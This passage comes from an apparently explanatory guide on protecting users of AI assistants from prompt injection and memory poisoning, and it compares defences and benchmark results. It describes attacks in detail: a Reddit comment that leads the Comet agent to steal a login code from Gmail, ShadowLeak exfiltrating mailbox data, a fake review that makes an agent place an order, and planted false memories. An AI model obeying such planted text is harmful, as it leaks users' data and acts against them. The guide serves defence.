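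Radware reported the flaw on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. Radware also showed that an attacker could make ChatGPT give harmful advice by altering the medical history in its memory. Blocking the routes attackers use to send out stolen data wouldn't prevent this kind of harm.

Marketers have tried a milder version on the public. In February 2026 Microsoft described "Summarize with AI" buttons that open an assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Over 60 days Microsoft found 50 different prompts like this from 31 companies, mostly by examining links in emails. The companies were real businesses in fields such as health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons are online.

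Clicking one of these buttons puts the company's words into the box where the user types. The model receives them as the user's own request, so a defence that separates the user's words from outside content doesn't apply. Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Microsoft counted attempts, and nobody has published how many memories those attempts changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

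Guarding against these links takes almost no effort. Microsoft advises hovering over a link to see where it leads and treating links to AI assistants with the same caution as downloaded programs. A user who wants a summary can also open the assistant and type the request themselves. This avoids the pre-filled instruction, though the page may still contain hidden text.

### Temporary chats

Users can keep an injected instruction from being saved to memory by opening strangers' material in a chat that doesn't save memories. In ChatGPT, the user has to choose between an "Unpersonalized" and a "Personalized" temporary chat before the conversation starts. An unpersonalized chat doesn't use memory, custom instructions or plugins, while a personalized one can use all three. According to OpenAI, neither kind creates or updates memories while the chat remains temporary. Claude's incognito chats also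 can't be used in later conversations.

Either kind of chat should prevent an unfamiliar page from planting a new memory. In a personalised chat, however, the page's instructions can still reach the user's existing memories, and an old false memory can still affect the answer. A user who wants an independent opinion on a large purchase or a medical question is therefore better off with the unpersonalised kind, even if the conversation involves no outside material.

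The studies by Pulipaka, Wang and Xie didn't test temporary chats, so the argument for using them relies on OpenAI's description of how they work. Temporary chats also protect only later conversations, so they don't stop a page from making the assistant leak something during the chat itself.

Notebookcheck found both options on a free account in Germany on August 29, 2026, although OpenAI's release notes mentioned only the Plus, Pro and Business plans. The main drawback is that a temporary chat disappears from the user's history unless they save it, and saving it ends its separation from memory. In *Add per-conversation memory controls for saved ChatGPT chats*, a user on OpenAI's forum asked in August 2026 for a way to keep a chat in the history but out of memory. Someone researching a subject over several weeks has to choose between keeping a record they can return to and protecting the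 assistant's memory from whatever they read.

Temporary chats also help only if the user recognises the risk in advance. A user can do this for an occasional web page, but not for an agent that handles their email every day.

### Switching memory off

Turning memory off is less demanding, because the user decides only once. While it is off, the assistant shouldn't save new notes or retrieve old ones. But this doesn't remove false notes that an attacker has already planted. OpenAI says that turning off saved memories in ChatGPT doesn't delete existing ones. If the user turns the feature on again, a false note can come back with the real ones.

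ChatGPT can also use details from past chats that it never stored as separate notes. When a user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules the information drawn from those chats for deletion within 30 days, but the chats themselves remain. If the user turns the setting back on, ChatGPT can draw on past chats again, including any in which it read planted text. A user who turns memory off because they suspect an attack should therefore also delete the suspicious notes and the chat they came from.

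Without memory, users lose a feature that many people find useful, and they have to repeat their preferences and explain ongoing projects each time. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures: factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and ChatGPT's success in following a user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These figures compare older and newer versions of memory, so they don't measure what a user loses without it, but they suggest that the loss grows as the feature improves.

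Switching memory off is probably worth it for someone who mostly asks unrelated questions, but someone who relies on an assistant to keep track of a long project may find it more realistic to use temporary chats for risky material.

### Reviewing and deleting notes

Rehberger and Microsoft both advise users to look through what their assistant remembers and delete anything they don't recognise. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, users can view and remove individual memories in the personalisation settings. ChatGPT lets users read and correct a summary of its memory, and it can show the sources behind a personalised reply, according to the guide site AI Toolbox. Those sources can help users spot a false memory when it affects an answer. Not every account has all of these controls.

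Reviewing saved notes works best against those that are plainly out of place, such as a rule to read a certain email before every answer. It works less well against a plausible preference, because few people could be sure whether they once told an assistant that they liked a particular brand. Notes that look like ordinary facts about the user are also the ones that most easily influence a model. Rehberger was able to plant dozens of false memories at once.

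The list may be incomplete as well. AI Toolbox, citing OpenAI, notes that ChatGPT's memory summary doesn't necessarily include every detail or source that memory can use. Since 2025 a background process has also picked out useful information from past chats, so users can't rely on seeing a "Memory updated" notice each time ChatGPT stores something. Asking the assistant isn't reliable either. In several of Pulipaka's tests on the live Gemini product, Gemini replied that it had saved a memory, but none appeared in the user's settings.

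Deleting a note may leave copies of the information in a past chat, a stored file or a connected app, and OpenAI warns that deletions may not take effect immediately. Deleting a chat does not delete any memory that ChatGPT saved from it. A user who finds a false note should look for its source in past chats, stored files and connected apps.

A user who clears the whole memory doesn't have to judge each note. Microsoft suggests doing this periodically, particularly after clicking a questionable link. The user loses the genuine notes too, but can write down the few that matter and enter them again. But if a false memory has already affected a purchase or led the assistant to send a file to the wrong place, deleting it only prevents a repeat.

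### Instructions stored outside memory

Agents keep information outside the memory that users can see in the settings. They also write files and save data in other programs, and they return to both in later sessions. Switching memory off therefore doesn't keep every planted instruction out of later sessions. A planted email, for example, stays in the mailbox, where the assistant can read it again. In Xie and colleagues' test of 486 cases, an attacker's text could persist in the agent's memory, its files or the data of connected tools. On average, 41.9% of attempts changed what the agent did in a later session. That rate may be higher than it would be for text hidden in a document, because each test began by giving the agent the attacker's text as a request.

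Stored text came back in every later session when the agent loaded it automatically, and in about half when the agent had to search for it. For people who use agents such as OpenClaw or Claude Code, the files that the agent reads at the start of each session are therefore the first place to check for rules they didn't write.

Success depended even more on what the attacker was trying to change. Attempts to plant false facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, attempts to change the agent's actions 35.5%, and attempts to change its preferences only 6.8%. Xie and colleagues attribute the low figure to the agent's existing criteria for making its choice, which a planted preference had to override. Users who state their own criteria when asking for a recommendation may therefore make a planted preference less likely to succeed, but this wouldn't correct a false price or account number.

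## Limiting accounts, connectors and permissions

Limiting access restricts what an assistant can do if it follows an injected instruction, while new conversations and memory checks affect the text the model reads. If a user hasn't connected a mailbox, an injected instruction to search the mail will fail because the software around the model has no mailbox to open. This follows the *principle of least privilege* in computer security, under which a program should have only the access its task requires.

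The limit has to be in the settings, because typing "don't look at my email" only adds more text to the context.

### A Reddit summary that opened Gmail

The flaw Brave found in Comet in July 2025 shows how much access an ordinary request can bring with it. In Brave's demonstration, a user opened a Reddit post and clicked the button for a summary. A comment under the post contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. Comet read them along with the rest of the page, and then it:

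1. opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address
2. started a login to Perplexity with that address, so that Perplexity emailed a one-time code
3. opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the code
4. posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment

With these the attacker could take over the Perplexity account. The user did nothing after clicking the summary button.

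In *logged-out mode*, a browsing agent works without the user's signed-in accounts. If Comet had worked that way, the theft would have failed because the Perplexity page would have shown no address, Gmail would have shown a login screen, and Reddit wouldn't have accepted a reply. Comet didn't need those accounts to summarize the post, since anyone can read a public Reddit post. But it would still have read the comment and tried to obey it, so the summary might have come out wrong.

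Perplexity made a first fix within two days, and Brave found it incomplete the day after. By August 13 the flaw seemed to be closed. After publishing its findings on August 20, Brave learned that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. Brave makes a competing browser and gave no success rate for the attack. A user who had kept Comet out of Gmail would have been safe from this particular theft whether or not the fix worked.

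### A product review that placed an order

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), from Seoul National University and elsewhere, got a web agent to buy something without telling it to buy. They exploited the way web agents read a page. The agent's software reduces the page to a numbered list of its buttons and text. To click something, the model outputs its number, and the software clicks the matching item on the real page.

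The team posted a product review that imitated an item in this list. The review looked to the model like a button for reading more reviews, but it used the number of the shop's "Buy Now" button. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the model tried to read more of them, and the software clicked "Buy Now" instead.

Most defences look for commands, but the review contained none, and the model was still working on the user's task. In the team's tests, ordinary injected instructions got past the best agent defences at most 0.7% of the time, while false data of this kind got past them up to 50%. An access limit works equally well against both because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

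The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and a browser agent called Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which labelled the items on a page with random codes that an attacker couldn't predict. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation before clicking, but the message didn't identify the button. Choi's *Agent Data Injection* also reports that the request for a summary ended in a one-click order, and that the attack still worked on Claude Opus 4.8, then among the newest models.

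A one-click order needs a shop account with a stored address and payment method. In logged-out mode, the same click would normally have led to a login page or an empty checkout form, and the user would probably not have bought anything. The agent would still have clicked the wrong button, though, and an attacker could have chosen one that works without an account, such as a link to another site. Most shops show their reviews to anyone, so the agent can usually still summarise them while logged out.

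### Where the agent browses

OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* says that in logged-out mode, the agent uses none of the browser's existing cookies (the small files that keep a person signed in to websites) and doesn't log in to any account without the user's specific approval. But the mode was a feature of Atlas, which OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said would stop working on August 9, 2026.

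Users can now get much the same effect by choosing which browser the agent works in. The table is based on OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*, and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Gemini Spark is Google's agent.

| Where the agent works | Accounts it can use | How to narrow its access |
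|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Only those the user has signed in to there | Clear cookies under Settings > Cloud browser |
| Built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app | Only those the user has signed in to there | Clear cookies in the app's settings |
| Codex Chrome extension (OpenAI) | Those in the user's own Chrome profile | Use the built-in browser when the task needs no account |
| Claude in Chrome | Those in the browser profile where it runs | Run it in a separate profile |
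| Gemini Spark in the user's own Chrome | Every site the user is signed in to | Turn off "Let Gemini browse for you" |

Gemini Spark may also use a remote browser, a new one separate from the user's own. In the user's Chrome, it can log in to sites with saved passwords if the user allows this. Users can delete permitted sites in Google Password Manager's settings, under "Gemini can sign in for you". Deleting a site prevents future automatic logins, but it probably doesn't end a session that is already open.

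A separate browser that starts logged out may not stay that way. In July 2026, OpenAI told users of the cloud browser to use it only on public websites that required no login or payment. The current version can sign in to websites, and it stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires. If someone signs in to a shop on Monday, the agent may still be logged in on Thursday when they ask it to look something up on an unfamiliar page. Clearing the cookies signs it out.

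By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new site in the cloud browser. Users can instead let it approve addresses that seem safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. The default helps keep the agent from opening an attacker's site. It wouldn't have kept out the planted comment in the Comet case, because the user would have approved Reddit.

Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that since December 2, *dots*, ChatGPT assistants that keep working between chats, have been able to use saved passwords once the user approves the login. If the password comes from the password manager 1Password, OpenAI says the model never receives it. This protects the password, but an agent can still read the account and act in it once signed in. OpenAI requires users to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money. Xcelcor suggests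 starting with a site where a mistake would do little harm and leaving the bank for later.

### A separate browser profile

A browser *profile* has its own cookies, history and saved logins, so a user can create one for the agent and sign in only to the accounts the task needs. Anthropic suggests considering a profile without access to sensitive accounts, and recommends against using Claude in Chrome on sensitive sites at all. Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, so anything visible there becomes part of the conversation.

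In the Comet case, a separate browser profile with no Gmail login would have prevented the agent from reading the code. The profile would have given less protection against the planted review if the user had signed in to the shop there to track a parcel, because the agent could then have placed the order. The profile also stops being separate if the user signs in to it with their main Google account, which can give it access to their Gmail and saved passwords.

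Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browser assistants in early 2026 to find out how much a fooled agent could reach. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that the researchers got around this in ChatGPT Atlas. A hostile page displayed a second site inside itself, and the agent copied that site's content into a form that went to the attacker. Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet met the conditions for the same attack, though the researchers didn't carry it out on them.

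Firefox's AI Mode, which could do the least of the seven, was also the least exposed. The study assumed that an injection would succeed, so it doesn't measure how often injections succeed against these products. It also shows why signing out helps. Without the user's cookies, a bank's page embedded in a hostile page would contain a login form and no account details.

### Why a connected mailbox defeats separate conversations

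Separate conversations keep strangers' text away from private data, but a mailbox contains both. Anyone can add to it by sending an email, and it may hold years of contracts, bank letters and password resets. When a user asks about today's mail, the assistant brings an attacker's text and the private messages into the same context. Starting a new conversation doesn't prevent this, because the assistant still has the same connector.

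Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack of this kind on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that gathers material for reports. The user had connected Gmail and allowed web searches. The attacker sent one email with instructions that could be invisible to a human reader. When the user asked for research on that day's emails, the agent read the attacker's message and a genuine one from the personnel department. It took an employee's name and address from the genuine email and sent them to the attacker's server in a web request.

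Radware calls this a zero-click attack because the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything in it. The victim did have to ask Deep Research to work on the mailbox, but people connect a mailbox for that purpose. The agent didn't ask for confirmation, and nothing on the screen showed the leak. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's device or company network couldn't have detected the leak.

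The agent refused Radware's first attempts, and later ones worked only some of the time. The final version of the email succeeded in every test, though Radware, which sells protection for agents, doesn't say how many it ran. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, so this email wouldn't work today. The combination that made the attack possible is still common, and Radware used a connected mailbox again in its ZombieAgent attack later in 2025.

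Logged-out browsing wouldn't have helped, because a connector has its own standing permission and doesn't rely on the browser's cookies. Disconnecting Gmail would have cut off the agent's access to both the planted email and the data worth stealing. If web access had been turned off for that task, the agent could still have read everything, but it couldn't have used Radware's route to send the data out.

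Other connectors have the same weakness wherever outsiders can add content. Radware lists shared files in Google Drive and Dropbox, calendar invitations, Teams messages and GitHub pages. People may also forget how much a work account covers. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) points out that Microsoft 365 Copilot can read any shared mailbox the user has permission to open. That can include a company's general enquiries address, which receives mail from strangers, and an employee who helps with it twice a year may not realise their assistant can read it. Microsoft turns on its own email filter for injections by default for some business plans.

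Telling the assistant to trust only emails from colleagues isn't a reliable alternative. Choi and colleagues describe how text in the body of an email can make a model mistake part of it for a separate email from someone the user knows. The mail software records the true sender, but the model misreads where one message ends and the next begins.

Some attacks don't come through the mailbox. In August 2026, Microsoft patched a Copilot flaw that the security company Varonis had found. According to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), the attack used a specially made link to run a prompt and send out sensitive data. Disconnecting an account doesn't stop an assistant from obeying such a link, but it leaves less data for the link to expose.

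OpenAI recommends using a connected app instead of the cloud browser where the app can do the job directly. This is compatible with limiting connectors. If a task needs an account anyway, a connector that only searches messages lets the agent do less than a browser in which it can click on anything. But the connector doesn't need to stay connected once the task is done. A user who needs help with a single email can also paste it into the chat instead of connecting the mailbox. The pasted text may still contain an injected instruction, but the assistant can't reach the rest of the mailbox.

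### Read-only access and Lockdown Mode

With *read-only* access, an agent can look at an account but can't send, change or delete anything in it. This would have stopped the attack in which hidden text made an agent forward every email containing the word "confidential". It would also protect files in cloud storage from an agent misled into trying to delete them.

Read-only access wouldn't have stopped ShadowLeak, which only read from Gmail and sent the data out through the web. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* advises workplace administrators, who can allow reading and writing separately. It says that data is less likely to escape when the assistant only reads through a trusted app, but that reading can still supply the data an attacker wants. Writing is riskier if an outsider might see the result. For example, the attacker got the stolen code from Comet's public reply on Reddit.

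Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that blocks many of the ways data can leave. Users with eligible personal accounts can find it under Settings > Security. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and disables Deep Research and agent mode. On personal accounts, it also blocks live access to outside services and writing through connected apps when these conflict with its protections. ShadowLeak couldn't have started with Deep Research disabled.

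Lockdown Mode removes much of what makes an agent useful, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes it as unnecessary for most users. It doesn't affect memory or uploaded files, and an instruction planted in a file can still produce a wrong answer. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that researchers had bypassed the mode and reached a user's chat history, after which OpenAI patched the flaw.

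A reasonable compromise is to turn the setting on for confidential work. Users can also leave it on and turn it off for a single chat, so they stay protected if they forget about it.

### Passwords and payment details

OpenAI tells users never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into a conversation, where an attacker could try to extract them with an injected instruction. ChatGPT's login form avoids this by sending the password straight to the remote browser without showing it to the model. The University of Washington team found that several other agents could read password fields, even though a person sees only dots.

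An agent with access to a shop account can spend money with a stored card, even if the shop never shows the full number and the agent can't leak it. The order in the Seoul experiment, for example, needed no card number in the chat. Users can remove the stored card before giving an agent access and enter it by hand when they decide to buy something. This takes a minute per purchase and blocks most unwanted orders, however the agent was tricked. For users who keep a card stored, a prepaid one would at least cap the loss.

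No one seems to have tested these measures against each other. The results in the table are inferences from how the three attacks worked.

| Measure | Step it blocks | Comet theft | Order from planted review | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out browsing | Reaching something of value; acting in the user's name | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Separate profile without email or banking | Reaching something of value | Stops it | No effect if signed in to the shop | No effect |
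| Disconnecting the mailbox | Reading; reaching something of value | No effect, because Comet used the Gmail website | No effect | Stops it |
| Read-only connectors | Sending or acting | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| No stored or pasted payment details | Reaching something of value | No effect | Probably stops it | No effect |

Anyone who both uses a browsing agent and connects their email therefore needs at least two of these measures.

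### What a logged-out agent can still leak

A logged-out agent still has the user's request and anything else in the conversation. If someone tells it that they are looking for a divorce lawyer, have £40,000 in savings and haven't told their spouse, a hostile page may be able to get those details without access to any account.

An assistant's memory can also expose private information, even if the user has connected no accounts. In November 2025, the security company Tenable showed in *HackedGPT* that an ordinary web page could make ChatGPT leak such information. In one attack, a user asked for a summary of a blog post that had a planted comment. The part of ChatGPT that read the page had no access to the user's memories or chats, which should have kept them safe. But its summary contained hidden instructions for the main model, which did have that access and followed the instructions when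 the user sent another message.

Tenable worked with OpenAI to fix some of these flaws. Combining logged-out browsing with an unpersonalised temporary chat is still sensible for research on unfamiliar sites, where the product allows both. Dots make this harder because they share memories with ChatGPT and, as Xcelcor notes, users can't currently view or delete individual dot memories.

Limiting access also doesn't protect the quality of an agent's answers. Planted text can make an agent recommend the wrong flat just as easily when it is logged out as when it is logged in, and the user may sign a lease because of that recommendation.

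The main obstacle to limiting access is that many useful tasks require it. OpenAI's examples for the cloud browser include comparing plans from inside a utility account, updating records in accounting software and tracking a package with details from a connected email account. Users can still grant access for one task at a time, for example by signing in to the utility company but not the bank and clearing the cookies afterwards. This works for a task that comes up once a year, but someone who wants an assistant to answer their email every morning has to give it continuing access to the mailbox and can only limit what else it can reach.

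## Wording the request, picking sources and choosing the assistant

Someone who wants an assistant to answer their email every morning can't disconnect the mailbox, but they can try to stop the assistant from reading planted text or obeying it. They can word the request narrowly, add a warning, keep the assistant to reputable sites, or choose an assistant that resists attacks better. These measures all lower the chance that an attack succeeds, but if one does, the assistant still has all the access the user gave it.

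### Narrow requests

When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, it recommended signed-in browsing mainly for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites", in a statement that Willison quotes. It described adding ingredients to a shopping cart as a fairly safe request, unlike an open-ended one to deal with the user's mail.

A broad request makes many actions look legitimate. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever the morning's mail requires, an email asking for last month's invoices looks like part of the job. If the user asks only for a list of senders and subjects, sending anything falls outside the request. A narrow request should also help the automatic checks in some products, which compare each action with what the user asked for.

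Wording a request more specifically has shown only a small measured benefit. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) gave agents tasks worded at three levels of detail. The most specific requests stated both the procedure and the value to use, such as the version of a program to install. The vaguest left the agent to take the value from text a stranger had written. Attacks on an agent running Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 50.0% of the vaguest tasks and 44.0% of the most specific. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the figures were 42.9% and 36.0%, apparently 6 of 14 tasks and 9 of 25. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be chance.

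A request can specify the action precisely and still omit a detail that an attacker can supply. In one of the tests, the user asked the agent to reply to a colleague, Lisa Wong, and send her a particular sales report, but didn't give her email address. The inbox also held a newer message signed "Lisa Wong" from a lookalike address, and the agent sent the report there. Users can close this gap by including addresses, account numbers and links in the request, though finding such details is often part of what they want the agent to do.

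*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested this weakness with 90 cases. In each, the user's request specified which source to base a decision on, and the attack tampered with that decision instead of adding a new task. For example, a user might ask an agent to book the cheapest room on a page, and planted text might make a different room look cheapest. Across five models, 17.0% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 15.4% with one that restricted the agent's tools. The restriction barely helped because the attacks mostly used tools the task needed anyway. A narrow request probably has the same limitation, since it discourages extra actions but can't protect the one the user asked for.

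### Adding a warning

A user can also tell the assistant to ignore any instructions in the material it reads. This warning is only more text in the context, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

Warnings can still help considerably. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that type commands into a computer. The benchmark has 40 tasks and 56 attacks, with instructions planted in places such as files and program output. Without defences, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step in the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a completed task did not show that the agent had ignored the attacker.

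To compare defences, the team chose 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, and ran them on five models. The warning put the user's task in brackets at the start and told the model to follow only that text. Each time the agent read a file or received output from a command, the software also added a reminder to ignore any instructions in it. With this warning, average attack success fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. Labelling each piece of outside material and adding a short reminder reduced it by 32.5 percentage points. Two separate safety models that screened the material left it at about 44%.

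A user can type the opening warning but can't insert a reminder after every step the agent takes. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure the opening warning alone, so the reduction is probably larger than a user could achieve with one sentence. Most of the five models were small, and one of them, GPT-4o-mini, is long out of date. The results also depend on the software around the model. When the team replayed successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, only 22.4% worked again.

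The warning's effect on ordinary work also varied. With the warning, the agents' task completion rate, as judged by a language model, rose by 42.4 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B. A blanket warning could plausibly interfere with a task when the material contains instructions the user does want followed, such as the steps in an installation guide.

Attackers can also adjust their text to get past a warning. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences of this type. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay particular attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, which a user could do by hand. Against a fixed set of attacks, success rates were as low as 1%. When an automated search revised the attacks, the rate rose above 95% for both defences. Human testers also found 265 successful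 attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

A warning is therefore most useful against crude, recycled instructions, which make up most of the injections researchers have found on the web. It takes a few seconds to type, but it isn't a good reason to give the assistant more access. Its effect also depends heavily on the model, as with the warnings against saving false memories.

### Strangers' text on reputable pages

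People who trust a website usually trust the organisation that runs it, but others may have written some of what is on its pages. On a shopping site, customers write the reviews, outside sellers write many of the listings, and advertisers supply the adverts. A reader can usually tell these apart by their position and design, but a web agent passes them all to its model as page content, as *Mind the Web* (2025) explains. The attack on Comet used a comment on Reddit, one of the best-known sites on the web.

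Seip and colleagues have a useful test for deciding which parts of a page to trust. They treat a part as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. A tax authority's guidance and an airline's baggage rules normally have no user-generated parts, but a shop's product page with customer reviews does, however reputable the shop.

Popular sites seem somewhat safer. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted instructions on the 10,000 most popular domains, and the highest concentration on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. Banking and air travel sites had comparatively low rates. But even among the top 1,000, rates were raised on job listing and shopping sites, where people might well want an assistant to compare offers.

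About a fifth of the planted instructions were in material that outsiders supplied and the site published, such as job postings and marketplace listings. Another 1.4% were in comments and other user posts, though the search missed most social media.

Users can easily mistake shared files for their own. In some of Seip's tests, the planted text was in a PDF shared through OwnCloud, a file storage service. The attacks succeeded in 76% of these tasks with one model and 67% with the other, compared with 13–38% when the text was on a forum or in a chat program. The tasks also differed, so this doesn't show that PDFs are always more dangerous. Seip's protective system treats any file downloaded from the internet as untrusted, and users can do the same with files that others share with them.

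Users have less control over sources when the assistant searches the web itself. They can give it a link or name the site it should use, which keeps out most unfamiliar pages if the assistant complies. They can also copy a product's specifications into the chat and leave out the reviews. This works for factual questions, but someone who wants to know what customers think of a product needs the assistant to read reviews written by strangers.

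### A test in which every attack failed

The choice of assistant can make a large difference. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against all 13, at rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. The model's family and training mattered more than its general ability, so the most capable assistant isn't necessarily the safest.

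The best results for a current product come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In auto mode, software checks each of Claude's actions so the user doesn't have to approve it, and scans incoming material for planted instructions. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable setting called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

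| Model and setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% (0 of 720 for each model) |
| Latest Claude models without the added safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% |

Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 70% less often with Auto-review than with Full Access. Users whose assistant offers automatic checks can therefore reduce their risk without switching assistants, by leaving those checks on.

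The comparison between companies is less certain. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results, so every tested model faced attacks designed for a different one. But Anthropic may have trained its newer models to resist attacks that had worked on Opus 4.7. In the competition, attacks that beat the most resistant models also often worked on others. Both effects could make Claude look better than it would against attacks tuned on each model separately.

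Trajectory Labs also used its own browser tools for both products, so the test did not cover the protections in the companies' browser extensions. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the article appeared, and both companies have since released newer models.

### How much zero successes can show

The 720 runs, none of which produced a successful attack, were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios. A model that resists a scenario once is likely to resist it again, so for judging how it would handle a new scenario, the sample size is closer to 72 than to 720. The result therefore doesn't prove that the true success rate is far below 1%.

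Suppose a model is vulnerable in a share q of all scenarios of this kind, and ten runs are enough to reveal the weakness. If Trajectory Labs picked its 72 scenarios at random, the chance that none of them would reveal a weakness is

(1 − q)^72

This chance is 5% when q is about 4.1%, since 0.959^72 ≈ 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with a model that is vulnerable in about 4% of such scenarios, though the true share could be much lower or even zero. If all 720 runs had been independent, the same calculation would have given an upper limit of about 0.4%.

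The 4% limit applies only to scenarios like those in the test. Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that by August 27, Johann Rehberger had found a different attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. Rehberger says the attack works 80% of the time.

### Attackers who revise their text

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows how much results can change when the attacker keeps trying. It tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed planted instructions and then with an automated attacker that made up to 64 attempts per task, revising them in response to the agent. The table shows four of the seven agents. Its last two columns separate attacks meant to change the agent's answer from attacks meant to make it change something in an application.

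| Model | Fixed attack | Revised attacks | Revised, to change the answer | Revised, to cause an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

Against fixed attacks, GPT-5.5 did best and Sonnet 5 did worse than Kimi K2. Against revised attacks, Sonnet 5 was the most resistant and Kimi K2 the least. A low success rate for fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant would fare against a determined attacker, and Trajectory Labs didn't revise its attacks against the models it tested. Sonnet 5 was also much better at refusing harmful actions than at keeping its answers accurate. Trajectory Labs counted only harmful actions, which helps explain why Sonnet 5's results differed so much between the two tests.

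Published results are hard to compare because companies test different things. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 separates results by type of use, while other companies' reports do not. In coding, an attacker that revised its text succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, but a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

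Someone choosing an assistant should look for tests of the product they will use, with its safeguards on and against attacks that adapt to it. They should also check how recent the tests are, because a ranking can be outdated within months.

### Meeting many attacks

Even a very low success rate can add up. If each attack succeeds with probability p, and a user's assistant meets n independent attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is

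1 − (1 − p)^n

The average for the Claude models without added safeguards was 0.09%, so p = 0.0009. For 1,000 attacks, the formula gives 1 − 0.9991^1000 ≈ 59%. The table applies the same formula to the two results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Success rate per attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 5.83% | 45% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |
| 19.03% | 88% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

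Here n is the number of attacks, and most pages contain none. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, an assistant would have to read about 99 million random web pages to encounter 1,000 planted instructions, and few of those would be attempts to harm the user. A person whom attackers target could encounter far more, especially if the assistant reads email sent to a public address.

The formula also assumes that the attacks are independent, but repeated attempts on the same target are not. In an earlier Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a success rate of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. One likely reason is that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, so an attacker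 who had already failed many times was less likely to succeed on the next try.

Attackers can also spread their attempts across many people. If an attacker emails 100,000 people whose assistants read their mail, a success rate of 0.09% would give about 90 victims. Each recipient's risk is low, but the attack may still be worthwhile because sending the email costs so little.

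## Distrusting summaries and recommendations

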